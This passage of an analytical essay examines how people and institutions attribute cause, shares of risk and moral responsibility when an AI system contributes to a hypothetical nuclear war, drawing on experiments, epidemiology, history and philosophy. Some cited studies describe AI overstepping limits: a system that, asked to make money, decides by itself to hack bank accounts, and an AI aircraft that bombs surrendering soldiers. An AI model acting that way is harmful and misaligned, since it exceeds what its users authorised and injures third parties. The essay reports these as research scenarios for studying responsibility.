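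Participants may have only meant that the professor was to blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke has argued that people exaggerate the causal role of those they want to blame. To test this, Hitchcock and Knobe gave 3,422 people, including 327 philosophers, two stories in which a rule is broken but nobody deserves blame for the result. In one, a pharmacist and a doctor both approve a drug, the doctor against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. The doctor's decision scored 3.9 as a cause of the recovery and the pharmacist's 2.5. In the other, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery when only one is supposed to. The misplaced wire scored 4.9 and the correctly placed one 2.7. The philosophers showed the same pattern.

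Nobody blames a wire, so blame can't be the whole explanation. The doctor's score of 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, though, so on average people didn't quite agree that the doctor caused the recovery. They only found this more plausible than saying that the pharmacist did. A nuclear war would also give people plenty of reason to blame someone, so Alicke's effect could well add to this one.

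The model in the false-warning chain is like the wire because it malfunctions while everything around it works as designed. People would probably name the model as the cause for that reason alone, but their view of it may also depend on whether someone else broke a rule.

*Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) starts from *Carter v. Towne*, an American case of 1870 in which a man had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could get it, and the child found it and was hurt. The court held that the seller had not caused the injury, because the relatives had been negligent. Their negligence seems to have affected whether the seller counted as a cause.

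In one of the four experiments, 240 people read about Suzy and Billy, who walk into an office at the same moment and set off a motion detector that needs two people to trigger it. Suzy is supposed to be there. When Billy was also supposed to be there, Suzy's average rating as a cause was 4.11 out of 7. When Billy had been told to stay away, her rating fell to 2.46, although she had done the same thing. In another version, one person was enough to set off the detector, and Billy's disobedience made almost no difference to Suzy's rating (4.53 against 4.62).

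Kominsky and colleagues think this happens because a broken rule makes people imagine a world in which nobody broke it. In that world Billy stays at home, and Suzy alone can't set off a detector that needs two people, so her arrival looks like less of a cause. If one person is enough, she still sets it off. The effect also appeared when the outcome was good, in a case where two people logging on at once accidentally deleted dangerous viruses, and when morality wasn't involved. In a game that Alex could win only with both a coin flip and a dice roll, the coin flip's rating as a cause fell from 5.19 to 2.88 when the dice roll he needed was very unlikely.

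Suppose the officers in the false-warning chain had orders to telephone the radar station before passing on any report, but didn't. The war would not have happened without both the model's error and their failure to call. The error is no smaller than before, but if these results carry over, people will see it as less of a cause. A developer would therefore gain from drawing attention to the missed call, apart from any legal argument about intervening acts. The effect should disappear if the state launches whenever any one sensor reports an attack, and both the AI-run sensor and a carelessly maintained radar report one. The results concern office motion detectors, so applying them to nuclear war is a large extrapolation.

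People use the same shortcut when they look ahead. In four experiments with videos, *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments* (Henne, O'Neill and colleagues) found that participants more often picked a rule-breaking factor as the cause of something that had not happened yet. Forecasters who expect an "AI-caused" war may be doing this too, if they are responding partly to how strange it seems to have AI in a warning centre.

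### An AI system and a human in the same chain

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on AI. In the basic story, a user asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly", and the system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Fifty participants rated from 0 to 100 how far the AI and the user had each caused the losses. The average rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for the user.

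In a second study, some participants read that the user had told the AI to hack the bank. The user then scored 82 and the AI 62, even though the AI did the hacking. So when people name a cause, they seem to care more about who decided to do the harmful thing than about who acted last.

In all four example chains, however, human beings act last. The third study is closer to this because it swapped the roles. When an AI told a human to hack the bank and the human did, the human scored about 83 and the AI about 57. When the AI asked only for money and the human thought of hacking, the human scored above 90 and the AI below 30. If the public judged the crisis-advice chain in the same way, it would mainly name the cabinet, but would still give the AI a large role if the programs had recommended the nuclear strike itself. It would give them a much smaller one if they had only advised regaining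 control of the strait and the cabinet had thought of using a nuclear weapon. (The human in the story is a thief, though, and people may judge a frightened cabinet less harshly.)

The ratings also depended on how much detail participants got about each part of the chain. When Carro and Lagnado told some participants that the developer had skipped security tests, those participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. The user's rating fell, while the AI's hardly changed. Other participants read about the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. They gave the user a rating of 25, compared with 51 among people who read about a single AI system, although the user did the same thing in both versions. The user's rating didn't have to fall, because participants rated everyone separately and the scores didn't have to add up to 100. Even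 if every sentence in it was true, an inquiry report with a chapter on each software component and a paragraph on the cabinet might similarly shift readers towards naming the AI.

Other studies disagree about whether people are harder on machines or on humans.

- Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, gave 298 people a story about a patient who harmed herself after talking to a therapist. An AI therapist and a human one got similar ratings for cause and blame. But people rated an unhelpful human therapist as more of a cause than the person who had trained him, while they made no such distinction between the AI and its designer.
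- The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study of almost 5,000 people, who put more blame on the human driver than on the car when both had made mistakes.
- Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, ran three studies with 628 people that included military decisions. Blame mostly followed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine.
- Dolan (2023), in *Held responsible, yet mere tools*, reports a study of AI driving assistants. Participants held the assistants partly responsible but still saw them mainly as tools.

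These results fit together reasonably well if, when people choose which cause to name, whether something broke a rule matters more to them than whether it was a machine. The results give little reason to think the public would automatically name the AI as the cause of a war or automatically excuse it.

Whether people are allowed to name the AI also matters. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as one where an AI system deletes a business's data. About 36 percent assigned some of the fault to the AI. After being told that the law doesn't permit this, they divided the fault again. In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim instead of the company that had deployed it. Much of this shift came from people increasing everyone else's share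 in proportion, and a stricter measure that allows for this put the figure at 27 percent. In a warning centre, the users are the duty officers. An inquiry that could name only people and organisations might blame them for some of what its members privately thought the model had done.

### Borrowing a rule from death certificates

Doctors have to choose one cause from many for each death, and they have had an international rule for choosing it since 1948. WHO's *Cause of death* explains that the main statistics count each death under its "underlying cause". This is either the disease or injury that started the train of events leading directly to death, or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the fatal injury.

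On the standard death certificate, the doctor writes the final condition on the top line and works backwards through its causes on the lines below. The technical note *Medical certification, ICD mortality coding, and reporting mortality associated with COVID-19* gives the example of a patient who dies of acute respiratory distress syndrome caused by pneumonia, which was caused by COVID-19. COVID-19 is on the lowest line, so it is the underlying cause and the death counts as a COVID-19 death. Part 2 of the certificate is for conditions that contributed to the death but have "no direct connection" with the events leading to it, according to the *Cause of death on death certificate Quick Reference Guide*.

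A certificate for someone killed in the false-warning chain, in the country that launched first, might look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1a | Burns |
| 1b, due to | Nuclear explosion over the city |
| 1c, due to | The rival's retaliation |
| 1d, due to | The head of state's launch order |
| 1e, due to | The AI model's false report |
| Part 2 | Very little time to decide; missiles kept on alert; hostility between the two states |

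If we choose the lowest line, we name the AI as the cause. This answer is clear and matches the ordinary sense that the false report set everything off. The rule also makes sense for prevention, since stopping the first event stops all the others.

But under the second half of the WHO's definition, the cause is the nuclear war, because burns from a bomb are an injury caused by violence and the war is the circumstance that produced them. The tenth revision of the WHO's disease classification has a code for war operations involving nuclear weapons. A statistician who used it would record the death under the means, without mentioning the AI. The definition works well for most deaths because a disease and a shooting are rarely both candidates for the cause of the same death. Here one event is both the start of a long train of events and the background to an act of violence.

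Where the chain should start is also unclear. A doctor filling in a death certificate stops at COVID-19 and doesn't add that a passenger coughed on the bus, because the form is about medical conditions. An investigator has no similar reason to stop at the false report. The report may have been due to sunlight on clouds, which the model misclassified because its training data was poor, and the ministry may have accepted that data because it was in a hurry to match the rival. Stopping at the first thing that went wrong would require somebody to judge what counts as going wrong, which is the same judgement about normality that the rule was supposed to replace.

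A condition in Part 2 also doesn't normally become the underlying cause, even though the officers' lack of time may have mattered as much as the report and may be easier to fix. The rule would be especially misleading for the crisis-advice chain, where the exchange of fire in the strait would go on the lowest line and the AI advice somewhere above it. An agency that counted disasters this way would record AI as the cause when it started the chain of events, but not when it turned a small clash into a nuclear war.

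The layout of a death certificate is more useful here than the rule for choosing one cause from it. An agency could publish the whole chain of causes for each disaster, along with contributing conditions, and decide before any disaster happens which line its main statistics will use. Anyone who preferred a different line could redo the count.

### Why historians still argue about 1914

The First World War suggests that better evidence would not necessarily settle which cause to name. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Germany promised to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, Austria-Hungary declared war, and Russia mobilised in Serbia's support. Germany's war plan required it to attack France quickly, through Belgium, before Russia was ready. Within six weeks of the shooting, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

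Historians know this sequence in great detail, but they seem to have proposed, dismissed and revived every conceivable interpretation of it, according to The Open University's *The debate on the origins of the First World War*. In 1919 the victors blamed Germany. By the 1930s most writers blamed impersonal forces, and in the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer returned the focus to German policy. The review essay *Guilt or Responsibility* finds that recent books examine the decisions of all the great powers, and that explanations centred on one government have fallen out of favour.

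Part of this disagreement arises because people compare the war with different alternatives. The assassination helps explain why the war began in the summer of 1914 and not in 1915, but it does little to explain why this crisis led to a general war when the Balkan crises of 1912 and 1913 had not. The same alliances existed during those earlier crises, so the decisions governments made in July 1914, including Germany's promise of support, are a more likely explanation. Someone who asks why the war spread beyond Austria-Hungary and Serbia will give more weight to alliances and mobilisation plans. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes historians as veering between long-term features of international politics and the decisions of the last weeks of peace, which is roughly what one would expect if they were answering different questions.

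Stating the comparison wouldn't end the argument, because historians also disagree about motives. Germany showed little interest in a political solution until the very end of the crisis, which could mean that its leaders had already decided on war. A review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians, suggests that it could equally reflect ordinary bargaining, in which each side holds out because only the danger of war will make the other compromise. The telegrams are consistent with both explanations. Investigators of the crisis-advice chain would have the same difficulty if a cabinet ignored an offer of talks for three days while its AI programs recommended escalation.

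Politics has affected the answers too. OUPblog points out that the Fischer debate took place during the Cold War, while West Germans were coming to terms with the Nazi past. 1914-1918-online notes that leaders in 1914 tried to blame their future enemies before the fighting had even started, partly because they needed support at home. A government that launched an attack because of a false report would have at least as strong a reason to blame the software, while the company that built it would have a strong reason to hold the government responsible.

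## Dividing a catastrophe among several causes

An inquiry into the crisis-advice chain might conclude that the war was "40 percent due to AI". That figure could stand for any of several quantities, which can differ widely. In the example below, AI's share of the war is 9 percent by one method and 67 percent by another, given the same facts.

### When causes have separate shares

Some catastrophes divide neatly among their causes. If AI-run drones killed one million people in one city, and missiles that had nothing to do with AI killed three million in another, then AI accounts for a quarter of the deaths.

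A war that arose from a crisis and bad advice together is harder to divide between its causes. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, gives the best-known argument against trying. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. But if one man makes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who did more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin, a geneticist, was writing about traits such as height, which need both genes and an environment. The article concludes that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to put a number on each one's part in an individual event.

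Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, starts with a case where it makes sense to ask how much each cause contributed. Gravity and electricity both act on a particle. Newton's law gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and physicists can add the two, so each has a definite part in the acceleration. But when genes and environment affect a plant's height, they have no common unit like force. A biologist also can't work out how tall the plant would grow with genes alone, because a plant with no environment doesn't grow.

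An AI program that recommends bombing airfields does little harm in a quiet year and much more when two navies are already shooting at each other. Because the harm depends on both the advice and the crisis, no particular part of the war can be attributed to the advice. But we can still ask how much the advice changed the war's probability, and most attempts to assign AI a percentage of a catastrophe answer some version of that question.

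### Why the fractions add up to more than 100 percent

Suppose the probability of nuclear war between two states in a given year is as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | No AI advisers | AI advisers |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Crisis | 2% | 6% |

The attributable fraction of a factor is the share of the outcome's probability that would vanish without it:

attributable fraction = (risk with the factor − risk without it) ÷ risk with the factor

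With both the AI advisers and the crisis present, the risk is 6 percent. Without the AI advisers it would be 2 percent, so AI's attributable fraction is (6 − 2) ÷ 6, or 67 percent. Without the crisis it would be 0.2 percent, so the crisis's attributable fraction is (6 − 0.2) ÷ 6, or 97 percent. The two fractions add up to more than 160 percent.

The fractions of wars attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100 percent, because a war that needed two causes counts in full toward both. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 crises with AI advisers end in nuclear war. Without the advisers, 20 wars would remain, so 40 of the 60 (67 percent) are attributed to the advice. Without the crises, 2 would remain, so 58 (97 percent) are attributed to the crises. If neither factor ever prevents a war, at least 38 of the wars needed both. The fractions are certain to total 100 percent or less only if no war needed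 both factors.

Epidemiologists often find attributable fractions that add up to more than 100 percent. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman published lung cancer death rates for American men. Each year about 11 in 100,000 died if they had neither smoked nor worked with asbestos, 58 if they had only worked with asbestos, 123 if they had only smoked, and 602 if they had done both. For men who had done both, the attributable fraction was therefore about 80 percent for asbestos and 90 percent for smoking. A tobacco company would be misreading these figures if it accepted responsibility for only the 20 percent "left over" from asbestos. The developer of an AI adviser would make the same mistake if it concluded from the crisis's fraction of 97 percent that AI could account for at most 3 percent.

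Lewontin warned that a simple change in the environment could completely alter a trait even if its heritability is 1.0, meaning that genes account for all of its variation in a population. Heritability is a share of variation, so it depends on which genes and environments are common. AI's share of the variation in war risk likewise depends on how common AI use and crises are. If the four situations in the table were equally common, AI use would account for 18 percent of the variation in risk, crises for 65 percent, and the interaction between them for 17 percent. If every government used AI advisers, AI would account for none of the variation, but removing the advisers would still cut the risk in a crisis by two-thirds.

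*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) says it is widely accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, even if one of them explains more variation across a population. An inquiry into one nuclear war also has only a single case to examine.

### Making the shares add up

Anyone who wants shares that sum to 100 percent can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of cooperation. The method introduces the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. The amount to divide here is 5.9 percentage points, because 0.1 points of the 6 percent would remain without either factor.

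| Order | AI advisers add | Crisis adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 6 − 0.2 = 5.8 |
| Crisis first | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 |
| Average | 2.05 | 3.85 |

AI gets 2.05 of the 5.9 points, or about 35 percent, and the crisis gets 3.85, or about 65 percent.

The neat sum depends on an assumption about how to divide the risk that neither factor would produce alone. AI alone adds 0.1 points and the crisis alone adds 1.9. The other 3.9 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value assigns half of them to each factor. This equal split comes from Shapley's requirement that the method treat the factors symmetrically, not from anything about the war.

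In *Causal Attribution Bounds*, Weitze (2025) argues that any division of the joint effect is defensible as long as each cause also gets all of the effect it would have had alone, and therefore proposes reporting the whole range. For AI the range is 0.1 to 4 points, or 2 to 68 percent of the total, and for the crisis it is 1.9 to 5.8 points, or 32 to 98 percent. "40 percent due to AI" is therefore a possible answer, but an inquiry that used it should explain why it assigned AI about 58 percent of the joint effect.

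The range gets wider if one cause brings about the other. Suppose governments switch on their AI advisers only because there is a crisis. Someone could then attribute all 5.9 points to the crisis, so AI's range would start at zero.

Weitze's conditions rule out some popular methods. Advertisers, for example, often credit a sale to the last advertisement the customer saw, even if that advertisement had no effect. Historians would be doing the same if they attributed a whole war to whatever happened just before the launch order.

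The Shapley value also depends on how finely we divide the causes. Suppose the AI advice has no effect unless both governments use it, and we count each government's program as a separate factor. Each of the three factors then gets a third of the 3.9 points. The two programs together get 2.7 points, so AI's share rises from 35 to 46 percent, although nothing about the war has changed. An inquiry could therefore change AI's share substantially just by choosing how many factors to list.

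### The probability that this war needed the AI

The attributable fraction describes what would happen across many similar crises. After a war, people usually want to know about the one that happened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's probability of necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have happened without a factor, given that the factor was present and the outcome did happen:

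PN = P(no war without the AI advice, given that there was AI advice and a war)

This is the but-for test with a probability attached. It equals the attributable fraction under two conditions.

The first condition is no confounding, meaning that governments with AI advisers do not differ from those without them in other ways that affect the risk of war. If hawkish governments are more likely to buy the programs, some of the extra 4 points comes from their hawkishness.

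The second is that AI advice never prevents a war. Suppose that in the 1,000 crises, the programs' advice prevents 10 of the 20 wars that would otherwise have happened and causes 50 others. There are still 60 wars, so the attributable fraction is still 67 percent. But 50 of the 60 wars would not have happened without the programs, so the probability of necessity is 83 percent. If the advice had prevented all 20 original wars and caused 60 new ones, the probability of necessity would be 100 percent. Without this condition, 67 percent is only the minimum probability of necessity.

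The same problem arises with disease. If an exposure doubles the risk of an illness, half the cases among exposed people are attributed to it, an attributable fraction of 50 percent. Some American courts have therefore accepted evidence of a doubled risk as showing that the exposure more likely than not caused a particular person's illness. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in 1988 that this fraction can be too low if the exposure causes people to fall ill earlier than they would have anyway. For example, asbestos might give a man a cancer at 60 that he would otherwise have had at 75. The asbestos would have caused the earlier cancer without adding to the number of men who ever get one.

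Even when both conditions hold, 67 percent is an average over all the wars in the group. An investigator who found that an order to bomb the airfields had been drafted before the AI recommended the bombing should use a lower figure for that war.

### Lessons from heatwaves

Climate scientists calculate attributable fractions for extreme weather by comparing the actual world with a simulated or estimated world without human-caused warming. Their work shows how two correct answers can appear to conflict. After a severe heatwave in western Russia in 2010, one team concluded that it was mainly due to natural variability. Another estimated an about 80 percent chance that Moscow's record July temperature would not have occurred without recent warming. In 2012 Friederike Otto and colleagues showed that the two findings were compatible. Natural variability explained most of the heatwave's intensity,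 but warming had made a heatwave that intense roughly three times as likely. Tripling the probability gives an attributable fraction of 67 percent, while warming's share of the extra degrees was much smaller. A newspaper could have reported either figure as the share of the heatwave "due to climate change".

The equivalent distinction for a nuclear war is between whether it happens and how many people it kills. AI advice could account for two-thirds of the probability of war without increasing the number of people the war would kill if it happened.

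A high attributable fraction also doesn't mean that a factor usually produces the outcome. In 2016 Alexis Hannart, Pearl and others found that human emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the 2003 European heatwave but almost certainly not a sufficient one. Similarly, the AI advisers rarely turn a peaceful crisis into a war, even though two-thirds of the wars would not have happened without them. Of 1,000 crises, 980 would have stayed peaceful without the advisers, and adding them starts a war in about 40 of those, or 4 percent.

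### Does causation come in degrees?

Some philosophers think Lewontin gives up too soon. Kaiserman (2016), in *Causal Contribution*, accepts that causation is all-or-nothing but argues that causes can contribute to different extents. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, compare this to a novel with two authors. Neither authored it "more" than the other, but one may have had most of the ideas.

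Their measure compares how close each cause came to being enough on its own. They divide the probability of the effect given one cause by the sum of those probabilities for all the causes that together produced the effect. In their example, a drunk driver crashes in a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 82 percent, and the rain 18 percent.

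In the war example, the risk is 0.2 percent with only the AI advisers and 2 percent with only the crisis. AI's contribution is then 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or 9 percent, and the crisis's is 91 percent. This applies the measure loosely, because Beebee and Kaiserman define it for causes that together guarantee the effect, and here the two lead to war only 6 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that the other cause is absent, whereas their formula leaves open whether it occurs. Under their formula, if a crisis occurs in one year in ten and half of all crises involve AI advisers, AI's contribution rises to 16 percent. AI's contribution to this war would therefore depend partly on how common crises are, which seems odd, though Beebee and Kaiserman accept that the measure is very sensitive to circumstances outside the cause. Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, would make defendants pay only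 in proportion to their contribution, so the choice of method could greatly affect how much a developer pays.

*Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* rejects the idea that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Sartorio's main objection is that a cause can be close to necessary without being close to sufficient, or the reverse, and there is no general rule for which matters more. In the false-warning chain, a nuclear war could not have happened without nuclear weapons, but states have kept such weapons for decades without fighting one. The false report came much closer to being enough to start the war that night, but another alarm or a reckless general might have started one without it. The weapons therefore rank first by necessity, and the report ranks first by sufficiency.

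Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, agree with Sartorio, although Beebee helped develop the measure in 2020. In their example, one author had the main idea, another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Anyone who asks who contributed more has to specify more of what, and "more causing" doesn't answer that. They recommend reporting the underlying quantity and dropping talk of degrees of causation.

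Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that degrees can be useful without a single correct scale. They cite experiments in which people's ratings rose steadily with how much an event had contributed to the probability of an outcome. Some participants were completely sure that something was a weak cause, so the ratings did not just measure confidence. Illari and colleagues add that scientists often have far too many causes to deal with. One map of the influences on obesity has 108 factors, and a plain list of them would be little use to anyone deciding what to change.

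An inquiry that finds a hundred contributing factors would probably need some way to rank them, but it could follow Baron and colleagues' advice with almost no extra effort. "Without AI advice, the risk of war in this crisis would have been two-thirds lower" is only slightly longer than "67 percent due to AI", and far fewer people would misunderstand it.

### Degree of responsibility

All of these measures need probabilities, which an investigator may not have. Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose one that doesn't. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. When the vote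 is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each has a degree of 1/6.

If a state launches when at least two of its three sensors report an attack, and all three falsely report one, the AI-run sensor fails the but-for test because the other two reports would have been enough. But if one of the other sensors had reported no attack, the launch would have depended on the AI-run sensor. That is one change, so k = 1 and the AI-run sensor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/2. The other two sensors also score 1/2. The total is 3/2, which is possible because these degrees aren't shares of a whole. If a single AI model had produced all three false reports, the model would score 1, since there would have been no launch without its error.

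The measure also helps with the worry that the NESS test counts trivial contributions as causes. If a president escalates when at least six of ten advisers recommend it, and all ten do, the AI adviser has a degree of 1/5. If there are a hundred advisers, all in favour, and the threshold is ten, its degree is only 1/91.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, which might be its best use here. When none of the three sensors reports an attack, each sensor's silence has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the absence of a launch, so one false alarm is not enough to start a war. If any sensor's silence had a degree of 1, a false alarm from that sensor alone could start a war, and the designers would know which sensor to fix.

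The measure's weakness is that it counts changes regardless of how likely they are. The AI-run sensor scores 1/2 whether the radar almost never gives a false alarm or gives one every week. Someone who wants the sensors' scores to add up to 1 could use the index from Braham and van Hees's *Degrees of Causation*, which combines the NESS test with a measure of voting power. The index would give each sensor 1/3, since the three are interchangeable.

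### Which number answers which question

The table lists the results for the war example, except that the degree of responsibility is for the three sensors.

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much lower would the risk have been without this factor? | Attributable fraction | AI 67%, crisis 97% |
| Given that there was a war, how likely is it that this factor was needed? | Probability of necessity | AI at least 67%, crisis at least 97%, if there is no confounding |
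| How can we divide the added risk so that the shares sum to 100 percent? | Shapley value | AI 35%, crisis 65% |
| How much does that division depend on a convention? | Attribution bounds | AI 2–68%, crisis 32–98% |
| Which factor came closer to being enough alone? | Degree of contribution | AI 9%, crisis 91% |
| How far was this factor from being decisive? | Degree of responsibility | AI-run sensor 1/2 |

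The probability of necessity is usually the best choice for an inquiry into a war that has already happened, because most people want to know whether the war would have happened without a given cause. The Shapley value is useful mainly for dividing a fixed sum, such as a compensation fund, when everyone has agreed to its even split beforehand.

Funders need to know how much each grant would lower the risk of war, and a cause's share does not measure that. Suppose AI advisers are already in use, a crisis is expected, and two grants cost the same. One has a 50 percent chance of keeping the advisers out of the crisis, and the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing the crisis. The first lowers the risk of war by 2 points on average and the second by 0.58, so the first is better, even though the crisis has the larger share on every measure in the table. Weitze argues more generally that people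 who can work out the effects of their options directly should do so and ignore attribution. The value of each grant also depends on the other. If diplomats have already prevented the crisis, removing the AI advisers lowers the risk by only 0.1 points.

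## Who is morally responsible

People can cause a war without deserving any blame for it. In the false-warning chain, an engineer who repaired the early-warning satellite a year earlier might pass the but-for test, because without the repair the model would have had no satellite data to misread. But the engineer did the job properly and could not have known that the repair would contribute to a war.

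Philosophers usually blame someone for an outcome only if two conditions are met. The control condition is that the person could have chosen differently and so affected what happened. The knowledge condition is that the person knew the relevant facts, or was at fault for not knowing them. Matthias (2004) combines the two in *The responsibility gap*, holding people responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. Even then, people deserve blame only if they did something wrong, so a surgeon who knowingly takes a justified risk isn't to blame when the patient dies.

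### Can someone be responsible without being a cause?

Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, argues that blame doesn't require causation. In one example, a chemical plant will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Both know this, but each chooses to keep reading a magazine. Neither worker's failure passes the but-for test, because pressing one button alone would not have prevented the explosion. If that excused them both, nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because two people behaved badly. Sartorio concludes that their joint failure to press both buttons caused the explosion, and that each worker is responsible for the explosion because each is responsible for that joint failure, even though neither one's own failure was a cause.

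In a second version, a machine in the other room is supposed to press the button, but the machine jams. Sartorio thinks the remaining worker is then responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself.

The NESS test would count each unpressed button as a cause, because one unpressed button was enough to let the plant explode. Sartorio objects that this kind of answer creates far too many causes. It would imply that a doctor who didn't operate on an inoperable tumour caused the patient's death, since the patient would have lived if the tumour had been operable and the doctor had operated. Whichever view is right, the first worker caused the same thing whether the other room holds a person or a machine, but what the worker is to blame for seems to differ.

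Sartorio's view has the odd consequence that replacing a person with an equally unreliable machine can leave people with less blame for a disaster. Suppose a warning centre sends a report to the head of state unless two officers in separate rooms both press "hold", and one night both neglect their screens. Each is to blame for the war that follows. Now suppose an AI program had replaced one of them and failed on the same night. The other officer would be just as negligent but, on Sartorio's view, would no longer be to blame for the war.

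### The candidates in the false-warning chain

| Candidate | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who passed the report up | Partial: could have held it back, but had only minutes | Fails, unless a required check would have exposed the error |
| Leader who launched | Meets it, though under extreme time pressure | Fails, if the belief in the attack was reasonable |
| Commander who bought the system | Meets it: could have refused it or demanded a second source of data | Knew that it would sometimes be wrong, but not when |
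| Developer | Controlled training and testing, but not how the ministry used the model | Knew the error rate, and probably the weak points |
| States that keep weapons on alert | Meet it: could have given leaders more time | Meet it: false alarms had happened before |
| AI model | Fails: it classifies data and can't decide to hold a report back | Fails: it has no idea what a report might lead to |

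The people closest to the launch knew the least about the error, and they acted years after the people who understood the risk had made their decisions. The commander and the states are probably the best candidates for blame because they had time to think.

Neither the commander who bought the model nor the states that kept their missiles ready to launch quickly are clearly guilty. If the model gave fewer false alarms than the software it replaced, the commander was right to buy it, even though it later started a war. The states would argue that a rival might be tempted to strike first and destroy missiles that can't be launched quickly. Whether the states deserve blame depends on whether that argument justified giving a leader only minutes to decide.

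### The responsibility gap

Matthias explains that, for ordinary machines, the operating manual determines whether the user or the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Users can learn from the manual what the machine will do, which gives them control over it.

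Machines that learn undermine this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the building's owner had no control over it. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control over the machine's behaviour to be fairly held responsible for it. Putting a human supervisor in charge may not help when the supervisor has worse information than the machine, as the officers do in the false-warning chain.

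The lift keeps learning after installation, but a warning model doesn't have to. If the ministry freezes the model, engineers can test the exact version that will run. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because engineers still can't predict every output.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used this problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He argues that the programmers aren't responsible if they warned buyers that this could happen, or if the system's choices no longer reflect their programming. Nor is the commanding officer, if the aircraft really chose its own targets. The aircraft isn't responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

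The false-warning chain fits this argument poorly, because the model misreads data and doesn't choose anything. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery takes on the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, and a warning model seems closer to the shell than to the aircraft. But Sparrow also asks whether a fighter pilot who destroys a target because an AI system misidentified it is still responsible, and the head of state is in the same position as that pilot.

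A more general weakness is that Sparrow assumes nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be responsible, and says that nobody is responsible when these children kill civilians. But most people would blame the commanders for arming children they knew they couldn't control.

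### Did someone upstream accept the risk?

That objection suggests a general reply to the gap, which is that somebody always chose to deploy the system knowing that it might go wrong. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" and argues that an AI system can't bear any responsibility, so all of it belongs to people. On this view, designers are responsible for the architecture, deployers for the setting in which they use the system, and operators for checking its output.

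This works well for the false-warning chain, since a false alarm is the one failure that every buyer of a warning system knows about. It works less well if everyone involved earlier took reasonable precautions. It also leaves a mismatch in scale between the wrong, such as a commander cutting a month of testing, and the millions of deaths that followed.

Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance. Before switching the system on, a general might declare that she will answer for whatever it does. Kiener (2025) explores the idea that taking responsibility is a normative power, roughly an ability to create new duties by an act of will, as in promising. The general could plausibly give herself a duty to explain, apologise or resign. It is harder to see how a declaration could make her deserve punishment for an error she could not have prevented, and Sparrow's worry about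 punishing officers unfairly would remain.

Some duties may not need a declaration. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability", and it applies when a person caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users may all be answerable in this way, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

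In the false-warning chain, nearly everyone who built, bought or operated the system would owe the survivors an explanation. That duty is valuable, but it doesn't resolve Sparrow's concern that there would be no one to blame and punish.

### Are gaps old and tolerable?

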